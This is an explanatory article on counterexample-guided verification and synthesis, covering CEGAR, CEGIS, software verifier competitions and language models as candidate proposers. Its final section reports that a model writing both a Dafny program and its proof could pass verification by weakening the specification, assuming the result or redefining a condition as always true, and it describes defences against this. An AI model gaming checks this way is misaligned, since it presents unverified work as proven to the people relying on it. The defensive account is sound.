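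The first false alarm shows only that 0 and 3 must be in different groups. The other five states (1, 2, 4, 6 and 7) can each go on either side, so there are 32 ways to split the group in two. Only the parity split proves the property immediately. The difference grows with the size of the counter. For a counter from 0 to 255, splitting by parity still takes one refinement, but splitting off bad states takes 127 and splitting off dead ends takes 128.

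A system can be unsafe even when a counterexample is spurious. If the counter adds 1 instead of 2, it reaches 5, but the first abstract counterexample is still spurious because the counter cannot go from 0 to 5 in one step. Splitting off the bad states 4, 3, 2 and 1 eventually produces the path 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The replay of this path succeeds, so the loop reports a real error.

### What the first experiments found

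Clarke and colleagues added their method to NuSMV, an existing model checker. They compared it with a version of NuSMV that drops only variables with no influence on the property. The 2003 paper gives results for four public designs and three industrial ones from the chip-design company Synopsys:

| Design | Variables | Variables dropped by the comparison version | Variables simplified by the new method | Speedup |
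|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterpress | 6 | 0–1 | 4 | 1.6× |
| Gigamax | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1.5× |
| Guidance | 40 | 30 | 34–39 | 1.2× |
| PCI bus | 50 | 4 | 12–13 | 4.3× |
| Synopsys 1 | 72 | 0 | 50 | 11× |
| Synopsys 2 | 101 | 0 | 84 | 15× |
| Synopsys 3 | 190 | 0 | 173 | 41× |

The gains were largest on the Synopsys designs, where the simpler method removed nothing. On the guidance design, the simpler method had already removed 30 of the 40 variables, which probably explains why the new method added little. Building the abstract model sometimes took more memory than building the original, but checking it usually took much less memory.

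The hardest test was a multimedia processor from Fujitsu. The new method simplified 144 of about 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. Neither the comparison version of NuSMV nor another leading model checker could handle the design.

However, the engineers had already done much of the simplification by hand. The full processor's description was about 61,500 lines of code. They wanted to check how data moved between its parts, so they left out three of its units, which reduced it to about 4,000 registers. They then removed the circuits that carry the data itself, which left about 500 latches as the starting point for the automatic method. Any proof about the reduced design would apply to the real chip only if these manual cuts had kept all the behavior that matters.

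### How later tools choose the split

Refining a model after a false alarm is an older idea than the 2000 paper. Clarke and colleagues credit Robert Kurshan's "localization reduction", which keeps only the variables closest to the specification and lets all others take any value. After a spurious counterexample, it restores some of the missing variables. It can only restore a variable completely, whereas Clarke and colleagues' method can keep just the distinctions that matter, such as whether a number is even.

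This kind of choice matters more for software, because even a short program can have an enormous number of states. *Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement Via Program Execution* (Kroening, Groce and Clarke, 2004) credits Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft with the first use of CEGAR on software. Their tool, SLAM, checks device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware.

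SLAM uses predicate abstraction. A predicate is a statement about the program's variables that is either true or false, such as "*x* is greater than *y*". The abstract program keeps the original's branches and loops but replaces its variables with one true/false variable per predicate. SLAM refines the model by adding predicates, each of which splits groups of states according to whether it holds.

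*Intro to SLAM* shows how this works on a driver that must never release a lock it does not hold. In a loop, the driver takes the lock and copies a packet count. If there is a request to process, it releases the lock and adds 1 to the count. It leaves the loop only when the count equals the copy, and then releases the lock. A model without the counts allows the driver to release the lock inside the loop, leave, and release it again. In the real program, the count has changed by then, so the driver must repeat the loop and take the lock again. Adding the predicate "the count equals the copy" to the model removes the false alarm, and the model needs no other information about either number.

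Each new predicate can double the number of abstract states, as Kim (2009) notes in *The software model checker BLAST*, so 20 predicates can produce more than a million states. According to *Lazy Shape Analysis* (2006), the classical loop wastes work by modeling parts of the program that no run can reach and by refining parts it has already proved safe.

Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues address this in *Lazy Abstraction* with a tool, BLAST, that builds a single model during the search and refines it only where necessary. In the lock example, BLAST would track the packet counts around the loop but not in the rest of the driver. *Software Verification with Blast* reports that they applied the tool to Linux and Windows drivers with tens of thousands of lines of code.

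Lazy abstraction determines where to refine the model, but the tool still needs to find a useful predicate. BLAST uses Craig interpolation to extract one from the proof that a counterexample is spurious. Suppose we cut the spurious path at some point. The first part describes how the system reached that point, and the second describes what must happen next for the error to occur. Since the path is impossible, the two parts contradict each other. An interpolant is a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both.

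In the example of the counter, the first half is "*x* = 0" and the second is "adding 2 to *x* gives 5", which means *x* = 3. "*x* = 0", "*x* is not 3" and "*x* is even" are all valid interpolants. They match the three ways we tried splitting the group, which took four, three and one refinements respectively. Interpolation therefore guarantees a predicate that removes the current false alarm, but that predicate may not generalize well.

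Sometimes no short list of predicates helps. Kroening and colleagues describe a program that copies characters into a buffer with 100 places but never checks whether the buffer is full. The error appears only at the 101st character, so a typical CEGAR tool would add predicate after predicate about the position in the buffer. Their tool, CRunner, runs the real program and uses the abstract model only to choose its inputs. It found the error after building and checking the model twice, without adding any predicates. Running the program makes errors easier to find, but proving a correct program safe is no easier, because the model must still become precise enough to exclude every false alarm.

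Kroening and colleagues also point out a weakness in the replay test. Some tools of the time replayed counterexamples with theorem provers that treated a program's integers as unlimited in size, although integers in C have a fixed size and can overflow. A replay based on an inaccurate description of the system can accept a false alarm or dismiss a real error.

### What current verifiers do

CEGAR is now one technique among many. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the latest annual competition for software verifiers, which evaluated 74 tools. It lists 24 common techniques, including CEGAR, predicate abstraction, lazy abstraction and interpolation. Many tools combine several of these, and CPAchecker, a successor to BLAST, uses more than half of the 24.

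The main C category had 36,402 tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time for each. The top three tools were:

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer, which is built around a CEGAR loop, solved fewer tasks than CPAchecker but won because the scoring weights six types of problem equally. False alarms and wrong proofs were very rare, but even the best tools left a large share of the tasks unsolved. Wrong proofs can still occur because a theorem about an algorithm does not rule out mistakes in the software that implements it.

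The competition also uses a version of the replay test. A tool that reports an error must provide a "witness", a description of how the error happens, and usually gets a point only if a separate program confirms it. A tool loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. Proofs are harder to check independently. The competition has witness formats for errors in every category, but it has no supported format for correctness proofs of several kinds of C program, including those with arrays or floating-point numbers.

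### How the roles differ from CEGIS

Both loops learn from counterexamples, but they change different things in response:

| | CEGIS | CEGAR |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The specification | The specification and the system |
| What changes each round | The program | The simplified model of the system |
| What a counterexample is | An input on which the program gives a wrong answer | A run of the model that breaks the specification |
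| What happens if it is genuine | The search continues with another program | The search ends with a real error |
| What happens if it is spurious | This does not arise with an exact checker | The model becomes more precise |
| What it means if there are none | The program is correct | The system is correct |

CEGAR checks a simplified model of the system, so a counterexample may reveal a flaw in either the system or the model. Replaying the counterexample on the real system shows which one is at fault. CEGIS doesn't need this step because its checker tests the candidate program itself. A builder who objects that a breaker's failure story is implausible is asking for something like the replay test, but there is no real system on which to replay the story.

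## What each guarantee depends on

A counterexample loop can support four claims: that an accepted program is correct, that a mistake will not recur once the checker has found it, that the loop will end, and that no candidate works if the loop stops without accepting one. Each claim depends on different assumptions, so one can fail while the others hold. For example, a checker that misses bugs cannot establish that a program is correct, but it can still help prove that a problem has no solution.

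Several examples below reuse the max(*x*, 3) problem and its 64 candidates of the form "if *x* ≥ *t*, return *x*; otherwise return *k*", where *x*, *t* and *k* range from 0 to 7.

### An accepted program is correct

This claim holds only if the checker is sound, so that any program it accepts meets the specification, and if the specification captures what the programmer wanted. A program could pass a sound checker and still be useless under the sorting specification that allowed [5, 5, 5, 5, 5].

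Jha and Seshia describe what a checker can establish in a framework they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis. An oracle is anything that answers fixed types of questions, or queries, about the specification. Synthesis methods differ mainly in which queries they allow:

| Query | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is this example correct? | Yes or no |
| Positive witness | What is an example of correct behavior? | A correct example, or nothing if there is none |
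| Negative witness | What is an example of incorrect behavior? | An incorrect example, or nothing if there is none |
| Counterexample | Can you find a fault in this candidate? | A counterexample, or nothing |
| Correctness | Is this candidate right? | Yes, or no with a counterexample |
| Crafted correctness | Does this made-up candidate meet this made-up specification? | Yes, or no with a counterexample |

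An example here is one piece of behavior, such as an input and its output. For max(*x*, 3), "input 5, output 5" is a correct example and "input 5, output 3" is an incorrect one. The framework also includes a query for inputs on which two candidates differ, which is useful when nobody has a complete specification.

If a candidate is wrong, a correctness query must return a counterexample, but a counterexample query may return nothing. Suppose a checker tries only the inputs 0 to 3, and the candidate is *t* = 7, *k* = 3. This program correctly returns 3 on all four inputs, so the checker finds no counterexample, even though the program fails on 4, 5 and 6. The proposer would get the same empty answer for the correct candidate *t* = 3, *k* = 3, so an empty answer doesn't prove that a candidate is right.

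Jha and Seshia model standard CEGIS with counterexample queries because some applications check systems whose correctness is undecidable. In those applications, every counterexample is real, but failing to find one does not prove the system correct. When the checker is sound, a correctness query can replace the counterexample query.

### A mistake does not come back

As long as the proposer fits every stored counterexample, it can't propose a failed program again. This guarantee holds even if the checker is unsound or the candidate space is infinite.

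The loop is no longer guaranteed to terminate if the store discards counterexamples. Suppose the store keeps only the latest one. The candidate *t* = 7, *k* = 3 fails on 4. The proposer then tries *t* = 0, *k* = 0, which returns every input unchanged. This program passes on 4 but fails on 0, so 0 replaces 4 in the store. The proposer can then go back to *t* = 7, *k* = 3, which passes on 0 but fails on 4. The loop can alternate between these two programs forever, although there are only 64 candidates.

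### The loop ends

If the store keeps every counterexample, the loop always ends when the candidate space is finite. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) gives the standard argument that every round excludes at least one candidate, so the candidates eventually run out.

Having finitely many inputs also limits the number of iterations. A new counterexample can't already be in the store, because the candidate passed every stored case. The max(*x*, 3) problem has eight inputs, so the loop can find at most eight counterexamples, even though there are 64 candidates. The loop can therefore run forever only if there are infinitely many candidates and infinitely many inputs, or if one of its steps never finishes.

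The loop can run forever when no solution exists, as in Dutertre's example of searching for a number smaller than every number, but it can also run forever when solutions do exist. If a solution exists and the proposer can list all candidates, for example from the shortest program to the longest, it will eventually reach a solution by always trying the earliest candidate that fits the store. This strategy doesn't work for real numbers, because they can't all be listed.

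Suppose we want a real number *c* between 0 and 2 such that *c* ≥ 1 − 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. Any *c* from 1 to 2 works. But if the proposer always picks the smallest *c* that fits the store, and the checker always returns the smallest *n* that fails, the candidates will be 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it.

Engineers face this problem when they use CEGIS to design control systems, whose parameters are often real numbers. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) and *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) solve it by requiring each new candidate to pass the stored counterexamples by at least a fixed margin. Each failed candidate then rules out all its close neighbors too, so the search of a bounded space ends after finitely many rounds.

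With a margin of 0.1, our example ends quickly:

| Candidate *c* | Smallest *n* that fails | Smallest *c* allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.667 + 0.1 = 0.767 |
| 0.767 | 5 | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.909 + 0.1 = 1.009 |
| 1.009 | None | |

However, a margin can eliminate correct candidates. If the space had ended at 1, the only solution would have been *c* = 1, and the loop would have wrongly reported that there was none. Both works suggest halving the margin and searching again when the loop finds no solution, which helps if some solution satisfies the requirement with slack.

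#### When CEGAR runs forever

CEGAR can also run forever on programs with infinitely many states. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives a three-line example. The program copies *i* into *x* and *j* into *y*, then subtracts 1 from both until *x* is 0. We want to prove that if *i* = *j*, then *y* is also 0 at the end. This is true because *x* and *y* start equal and change by the same amount.

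A typical CEGAR tool would start with a false alarm in which the program skips the loop, then add predicates such as *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. The next false alarm goes through the loop once, so the tool adds *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. The one after that goes through twice, so the tool adds *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, and so on without end. Each refinement removes the current false alarm, but the tool never finds the predicate *x* = *y*, which would rule out all of them.

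Interpolation, the method BLAST uses to find predicates, does not necessarily solve this, because an interpolant only has to explain one particular run. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, gives the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and each pass through the loop replaces *a* with *b* and *b* with *a* + *b*. The goal is to prove that *a* is never negative at the end. For a run with two passes, "*b* is at least 1" is a valid interpolant after the first pass, since the second pass copies *b* into *a*. But another pass could make this statement false. If *b* were 1 and *a* were −5, the next *b* would be −4. A proof for any number of passes needs a statement that every pass preserves, such as "*a* and *b* are both at least 0".

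Jhala and McMillan solve this by restricting which predicates the tool may use. At level *k*, predicates can contain only numbers from −*k* to *k*, and the tool moves to the next level only when it can't remove a false alarm at the current one. In the example above, the tool can't use *x* = 1 at level 0, so it has to find a more general explanation and arrives at *x* = *y*.

Jhala and McMillan prove that this method ends whenever some finite set of predicates is enough to prove the property. Each level contains finitely many predicates, every round either adds a new one or moves up a level, and the tool never has to go beyond the level that contains a sufficient set. If no such set exists, the method may run forever. Adding every possible predicate in turn would give the same guarantee, but they reject this as impractical because it would add too many predicates.

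Refinement may never finish, even on a finite system. Clarke and colleagues' method does finish on finite systems, because each refinement splits a group of real states. A tool that refines its model by adding predicates may instead keep separating values that the program never takes. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes a system with only one state on which a common way of choosing predicates never finishes.

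### If nothing fits the store, no candidate works

Suppose we limit *k* to 0, 1 or 2 in the max(*x*, 3) problem, which leaves 24 candidates. The correct output for input 0 is 3, but every candidate returns either 0 (if *t* = 0) or *k*, which is at most 2. This one input therefore rules out all 24 candidates, and the loop can report that none of them works.

This conclusion requires every stored counterexample to be genuine and the proposer to search the whole candidate space. It does not require a sound checker, and one that only ever tried input 0 would have been enough here.

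A single false counterexample can make the loop reject every correct program. With the original 64 candidates, the store might correctly record that input 4 should give 4 but wrongly record that input 5 should give 3. Only programs with *k* = 3 and *t* of at least 6 satisfy the second entry, and they all return 3 on input 4. The loop would report that no candidate works, although the programs with *k* = 3 and *t* = 3 or 4 are correct.

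*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* describes numerical solvers that allow a small numerical error. Any candidate they accept is correct, but the counterexamples they return may be false, so a loop that uses these solvers may wrongly report that no candidate exists.

#### Ruling out infinitely many programs

The same argument can work for infinite candidate spaces. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, consider the task of returning the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*, using only addition, *x*, *y*, 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such programs, but each computes *ax* + *by* + *c* for some whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Four inputs rule them all out:

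- When *x* and *y* are both 0, the output must be 0, so *c* = 0.
- When *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the output must be 1, so *a* = 1.
- When *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the output must be 1, so *b* = 1.
- When *x* and *y* are both 1, the output must be 1, but the program returns 2.

This kind of proof can also show that a program is as simple as possible. A program with one "if" can return the larger number, and the argument above shows that no program using these operations can do so without an "if".

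Hu, Breck and colleagues built a tool called NOPE to find such proofs automatically. It converts the rules for building candidates into a program that makes arbitrary choices, so that each path through the program builds one candidate and runs it on all the stored inputs. A verifier, SeaHorn, checks whether any path gives the right output on every input. SeaHorn is reliable when it reports that no such path exists, which is enough for an impossibility proof, but not when it reports that one does. NOPE runs a separate synthesizer in parallel to find actual candidates.

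NOPE proved that 59 of 132 test problems had no solution, in about 16 seconds on average, and needed between one and nine inputs for each. Existing synthesizers could not prove this for any of them. The running time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) presents a second tool, NAY, which solved 70 of the 132 problems, including 11 that NOPE could not. NAY calculates which outputs the candidates can produce on the stored inputs. Suppose the task is to compute 2*x* + 2, but the programs can only add *x* in groups of three. On input 1, they can return 0, 3, 6 and so on, but never the required 4. For programs built from whole-number addition, subtraction and conditions, this calculation is exact, so NAY can always determine whether some candidate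 fits any given finite set of stored inputs.

But on some impossible problems, the loop never reaches this point. For example, no constant is larger than every input, but the largest stored input plus 1 fits any finite store, so a loop searching for such a constant will always find another candidate. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a synthesis problem has a solution, so we can't infer whether a solution exists from the fact that the loop is still running.

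A CEGAR proof relies on the same argument, except that the candidates are runs that might reach an error. The proof holds only if the abstract model includes every real run and the model checker examines every run of that model.

### Whether better counterexamples let the loop solve more problems

When the candidate space is infinite, the kind of counterexample could determine whether the loop ever finds a solution. Jha and Seshia study this with a simplified model in which each program is a set of whole numbers that represent its behaviors. The proposer receives a stream of correct examples that eventually includes every number in the target set. A counterexample is a number in the candidate set but not in the target set.

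In this model, the loop succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct candidate and keeps it in every later round. The loop does not have to detect that this has happened, so success in this sense is weaker than termination.

**Smallest counterexamples.** *Are There Good Mistakes?* gives an example in which small counterexamples seem essential. The task is to find a rectangle on an infinite grid, with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). A checker that always returns the wrongly included point nearest the center will return points just outside the edges, such as (0, 2) and (2, 0), which soon reveal the whole boundary, whereas arbitrary counterexamples could be far from it.

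However, the loop can solve the same problems even if the checker doesn't always return the smallest counterexample. Jha and Seshia prove this by showing how the proposer can find the smallest one with an ordinary checker. Suppose the checker returns 100 as a counterexample to some candidate. The proposer can submit the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and so on, skipping numbers that are not in the candidate. The first set to produce a counterexample contains the smallest one. This takes at most 101 extra queries, or about seven if the proposer repeatedly halves the range.

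**Counterexamples below a fixed size.** Some checkers, such as bounded model checkers, can only find counterexamples up to a certain size. Jha and Seshia prove that this limit makes some problems unsolvable. An example from *Are There Good Mistakes?*, which uses it for a related point, shows why. Suppose the target is either the set of all whole numbers or that set with one number missing, and the checker only returns numbers below 1,000. If the missing number is 1,000 or more, the checker will never return it. The correct examples don't help either, because a number that hasn't appeared yet might still appear later. An ordinary checker would return the missing number as soon as the proposer submitted the set of all whole numbers.

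**Counterexamples smaller than a past correct example.** Engineers often simulate a system only for as long as the longest run they know to be correct. In Jha and Seshia's model, this corresponds to a checker that returns only counterexamples smaller than a correct example the proposer has already seen. They conclude that this checker is strictly weaker than an ordinary one if the proposer has unlimited memory.

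It can't be stronger, because a proposer with an ordinary checker can imitate it. Whenever a counterexample is too large, the proposer removes that number from the candidate and submits the rest, until the checker returns a small enough counterexample or finds none.

To show that the limited checker is weaker, Jha and Seshia consider targets of the form {0, 1, …, *i*}. Every counterexample is then larger than every correct example, so the limited checker never returns one. These targets alone don't show that it is weaker, because the loop can succeed without any checker by guessing all numbers up to the largest correct example so far. The argument works if the target might also be the set of all whole numbers and the proposer isn't told when the correct examples have run out. No finite list of examples can then show whether the target has an upper limit, but an ordinary checker can reveal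 one by returning a number above it.

Jha and Seshia conclude that when the proposer has finite memory, each checker lets it solve problems that the other doesn't. The limited checker can help because its answers depend on the largest correct example so far, which the proposer may no longer have in memory. The proposer can submit small test sets, observe which ones produce a counterexample, and use the results to estimate that example's size and then reconstruct the earlier examples.

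But this advantage disappears if the proposer can also store one number, the largest correct example. The proposer can then give an ordinary checker only the part of each candidate below that number and get equivalent answers. The proof about smallest counterexamples allows this storage, so the claimed advantage seems to need a stricter definition of finite memory than the one Jha and Seshia give.

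### How many counterexamples the loop needs

If the candidate space is finite, the loop will end, but it may take many rounds. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a problem with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard by showing that it is at least as hard as the set cover problem. In set cover, the task is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the wrong programs, and each input corresponds to the set of wrong programs that fail on it.

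In the max(*x*, 3) problem, inputs 2 and 4 together rule out every wrong program, but finding such a small set is hard in general. The loop can succeed with more counterexamples than necessary, so the theorem does not mean that finding a correct program is equally hard.

Jha and Seshia use the teaching dimension, a concept from learning theory, to estimate how many examples the loop needs. For each program in the space, we find the smallest number of examples that would distinguish it from every program that behaves differently. The teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers.

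Suppose there are eight inputs and nine programs. One program always returns 0. Each of the others returns 1 on exactly one input, different for each program, and 0 on the rest. Each of those eight programs can be identified from one example, the input on which it returns 1. But identifying the program that always returns 0 takes all eight inputs, because each input rules out only one alternative. The teaching dimension is therefore 8, the highest possible here, since it is always at most the number of different programs minus one.

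Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples the loop needs in the worst case, but this holds only if the examples alone have to identify the right program. A loop with correctness queries can need fewer. For example, if "always return 0" is correct and the proposer tries it first, the checker confirms it and the loop ends with no counterexamples. If the proposer tries the other eight programs first, the loop needs eight counterexamples, because each one eliminates only one program.

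The teaching dimension therefore matters most when the checker cannot confirm that a program is correct. If inputs had 32 bits instead of eight, identifying the program that always returns 0 from examples alone would take about 4.3 billion examples, while a sound checker could confirm it with one answer.

### What someone running the loop may claim

| Guarantee | What it depends on | What you may claim |
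|---|---|---|
| An accepted program is correct | A sound checker and a specification that captures what you want | "This program does what we wanted." If the checker is not sound, only "our search found no fault." |
| A mistake does not come back | A store that keeps every counterexample and a proposer that fits all of them | "No later candidate will fail on a case we have stored." |
| The loop ends | The two conditions above for mistakes not coming back, steps that always finish, and finitely many candidates or inputs. For CEGAR, a finite system and refinements that always split its real states | "We will get an answer eventually", but not "soon" |
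| If nothing fits the store, no candidate works | Genuine counterexamples and a proposer that searches the whole candidate space | "No program in this candidate space works", but not "no program works" |

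## Using a language model as the proposer

In most of the loops described so far, the proposer is a solver, but a language model can take its place. The model writes a candidate from a description of the task, and when the checker finds a counterexample, the system adds it to the prompt and asks again. A model trained on a lot of existing code may guess a long program that a solver would take hours to find. But unlike a solver, it may propose a program that fails on the stored counterexamples.

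### Which guarantees survive

An accepted program is still correct when a language model proposes it, because a sound checker examines the candidate itself, whoever or whatever wrote it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that was found with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning to accept the result.

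The guarantee that a mistake does not come back is weaker with a language model. A solver proposes only candidates that satisfy the stored counterexamples, but a language model just reads them as text. In the max(*x*, 3) problem, a model could propose *t* = 7, *k* = 3 again after the checker had refuted it with the input 4. CEGIS assumes that the proposer won't repeat a refuted mistake, and *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the assumption that language models break. A simple remedy is to run each new candidate on the stored cases and reject it if it fails any of them. This keeps old mistakes from reaching the checker, but the model can still make them, so the loop may never end. Engineers therefore limit the number of attempts.

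When a language model runs out of attempts, we learn almost nothing about whether a solution exists, whereas a failed exhaustive search shows that no candidate works. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave language models 433 tasks, all known to have solutions, that each asked for a small machine to meet a logical specification. They asked one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the same question repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task, without telling it what had gone wrong. It often repeated wrong answers, and on one of these solvable tasks it failed 522 times.

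Qwen solved at most 50 of the tasks, and GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, solved up to 229 with one attempt per task. The symbolic tool ltlsynt produced solutions for 396. A language model is therefore not always the best proposer, even when a sound checker is available.

A language model can also be combined with a symbolic search. In *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026), the language model only estimates which way of extending a partial program is most promising. A symbolic search keeps track of the remaining candidates, and when a counterexample refutes a partial program, the search discards every completion of that program. A refuted candidate therefore can't return, however highly the model rates it. *LimICE* (2026) first uses a language model to propose loop invariants, with a symbolic learner as a fallback.

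### Learning patterns from counterexamples

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, tested how much counterexamples help when the model is free to ignore them. The model had to work out a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings labeled as matching or not matching it. For example, `(ab|ac)*` matches any sequence of "ab" and "ac", such as "abacab".

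The checker in this study is exact. It converts the candidate and the hidden pattern into automata, then builds automata that accept only the strings on which the two disagree. If there are no such strings, the candidate is correct. Otherwise, the checker picks a varied set of them as counterexamples.

Many of these strings differ only in unimportant details, so Liu and colleagues grouped them into clusters. If the candidate is wrong about "S2#run", "S8#run" and every similar string with another digit, the model receives the single entry "S[0-9]#run". This addresses the problem in the 334,455 example, where each counterexample gave the proposer almost no new information.

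They compared three methods, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The first used up to 3,000 random labeled strings and no counterexamples. The second used clustered counterexamples over at most 12 rounds. The third added two steps, reflection and repair. In the reflection step, the model reads its previous reasoning and explains what went wrong. In the repair step, the system checks that the new pattern has valid syntax and labels all the stored examples correctly. If not, it tells the model which examples the pattern mislabeled and asks again, for up to three attempts.

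The table shows the share of successful runs. Depth is the number of repetition operators nested inside one another. The extended patterns also allow features such as negation.

| Patterns | Random examples | Clustered counterexamples | With reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
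| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

On the hardest simple patterns, the number of successful runs rose from 2 to 24 out of 63. In both of the hardest groups, more than half of the improvement came from the counterexamples alone. Counterexamples also usually used fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, than random examples did. Reflection and repair raised the success rate further but used more tokens.

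The repair step exists because the model sometimes returned patterns that contradicted examples already in its prompt. Unlike a solver, this step doesn't guarantee that the pattern agrees with every stored example, because if all three attempts fail, the system keeps the one with the best score.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the full method one at a time, with one run per pattern:

| Version | Simple, depth 2 | Simple, depth 3 | Extended, depth 1 | Extended, depth 2 |
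|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 77.8% |
| Individual strings instead of clusters | 47.6% | 52.4% | 76.2% | 61.1% |
| No repair | 66.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| No reflection | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| No instruction to prefer simple patterns | 85.7% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 83.3% |

Clustering helped in every column. The evidence for reflection is weak, since results on the extended patterns were better without it, although the gap at depth 2 is only about two patterns. Repair helped mainly on the simple patterns. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, but when the model wrote ten candidates at once and the system kept the best, the results were no better than with clustered counterexamples and a single candidate.

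The syntax instructions and the choice of model mattered as much as the design of the loop. In a simpler version of the method, telling the model exactly which syntax to use raised success on depth-1 patterns from 14.3% to 71.4%, so many of the earlier failures were probably invalid patterns rather than wrong ideas. With GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the full method solved 85.7% of the depth-4 patterns, compared with 38.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

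### Feedback on the faulty step

A counterexample shows that a candidate is wrong but not where the model's reasoning went wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LORIS, a tool that looks for the faulty step while trying to find loop invariants for C programs. The verifier Frama-C checks that a proposed invariant is true before the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the desired result when the loop ends.

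In one example, a counter *j* starts at 1 and rises by 1 on each of *m* passes, while a variable *a*, which starts at 0, goes up or down by 1. We want to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. The model correctly proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, but it omitted the condition that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1, without which the invariant doesn't imply the result.

When the model learned only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the useful one with "*a* is between −*m* and *m*". The loop doesn't preserve this statement on its own, because a pass that starts with *a* = *m* could raise *a* to *m* + 1. LORIS instead proceeds as follows:

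1. Ask the model for a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed.
2. Use a separate session of the model to translate each step into a logical implication.
3. Check each implication with the solver Z3.
4. Tell the model which step is invalid and ask for new invariants.

Here the model's proof derived "*j* equals *m* + 1" from "*j* is greater than *m*". Z3 rejected that step, and the model then added the missing limit.

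Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 programs with one loop each, and on 50 more that involve non-linear arithmetic, such as products of variables. They ran every tool five times per program and counted a program as solved if at least one run succeeded. The two baselines, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, also use language models, but they give them counterexamples and use symbolic methods to assemble an invariant from the pieces that the model suggests. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

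| Tool | Solved, main set (460) | Successful runs, main set | Solved, non-linear set (50) | Tokens per success, main set (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 45 | 8,296 / 2,738 |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 25 | 4,477 / 666 |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 42 | 2,344 / 406 |

LORIS solved the most programs with each of the five models tested. But with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, Clause2Inv had a slightly higher share of successful runs (82.6% against 81.9%).

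These results don't show how much of the advantage comes from pointing out the faulty step, because the tools differ in other ways. With GPT-4.1, 882 of LORIS's 2,141 successful runs succeeded only after feedback, but some of them might have succeeded if the model had just tried again. A better test would change only LORIS's feedback, replacing it with a counterexample or a plain request to retry.

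The feedback can be wrong. Li and colleagues inspected 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 were accurate. One kind of error was translating the instruction "add 1 to *x*" as the impossible equation *x* = *x* + 1. Such errors can mislead the model and waste attempts, but they can't make LORIS accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C still checks every final answer.

LORIS also has trouble when the model misunderstands the program as a whole. In one failed case, a branch that made a variable negative could never run. The model did not notice that the variable was never negative and kept trying to repair its invariants for negative values.

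### Writing the program and the proof together

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a single file can contain a program, its specification and the hints the verifier needs to prove the program correct. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a model writes the program and the hints, and the verifier's error messages guide the next attempt. On 250 competition problems with specifications, the loop produced verified programs for 56.4%, while a single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6%. AxDafny could make up to 20 attempts, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts.

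A model that writes the whole file could also pass the check by weakening the specification or telling Dafny to assume the result. AxDafny therefore checks that all the original conditions remain and rejects commands that skip a proof. A second model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true. This second model is thus part of the checker, but it isn't guaranteed to catch every trick. It is safer to keep the specification in a file that the proposer can't change.

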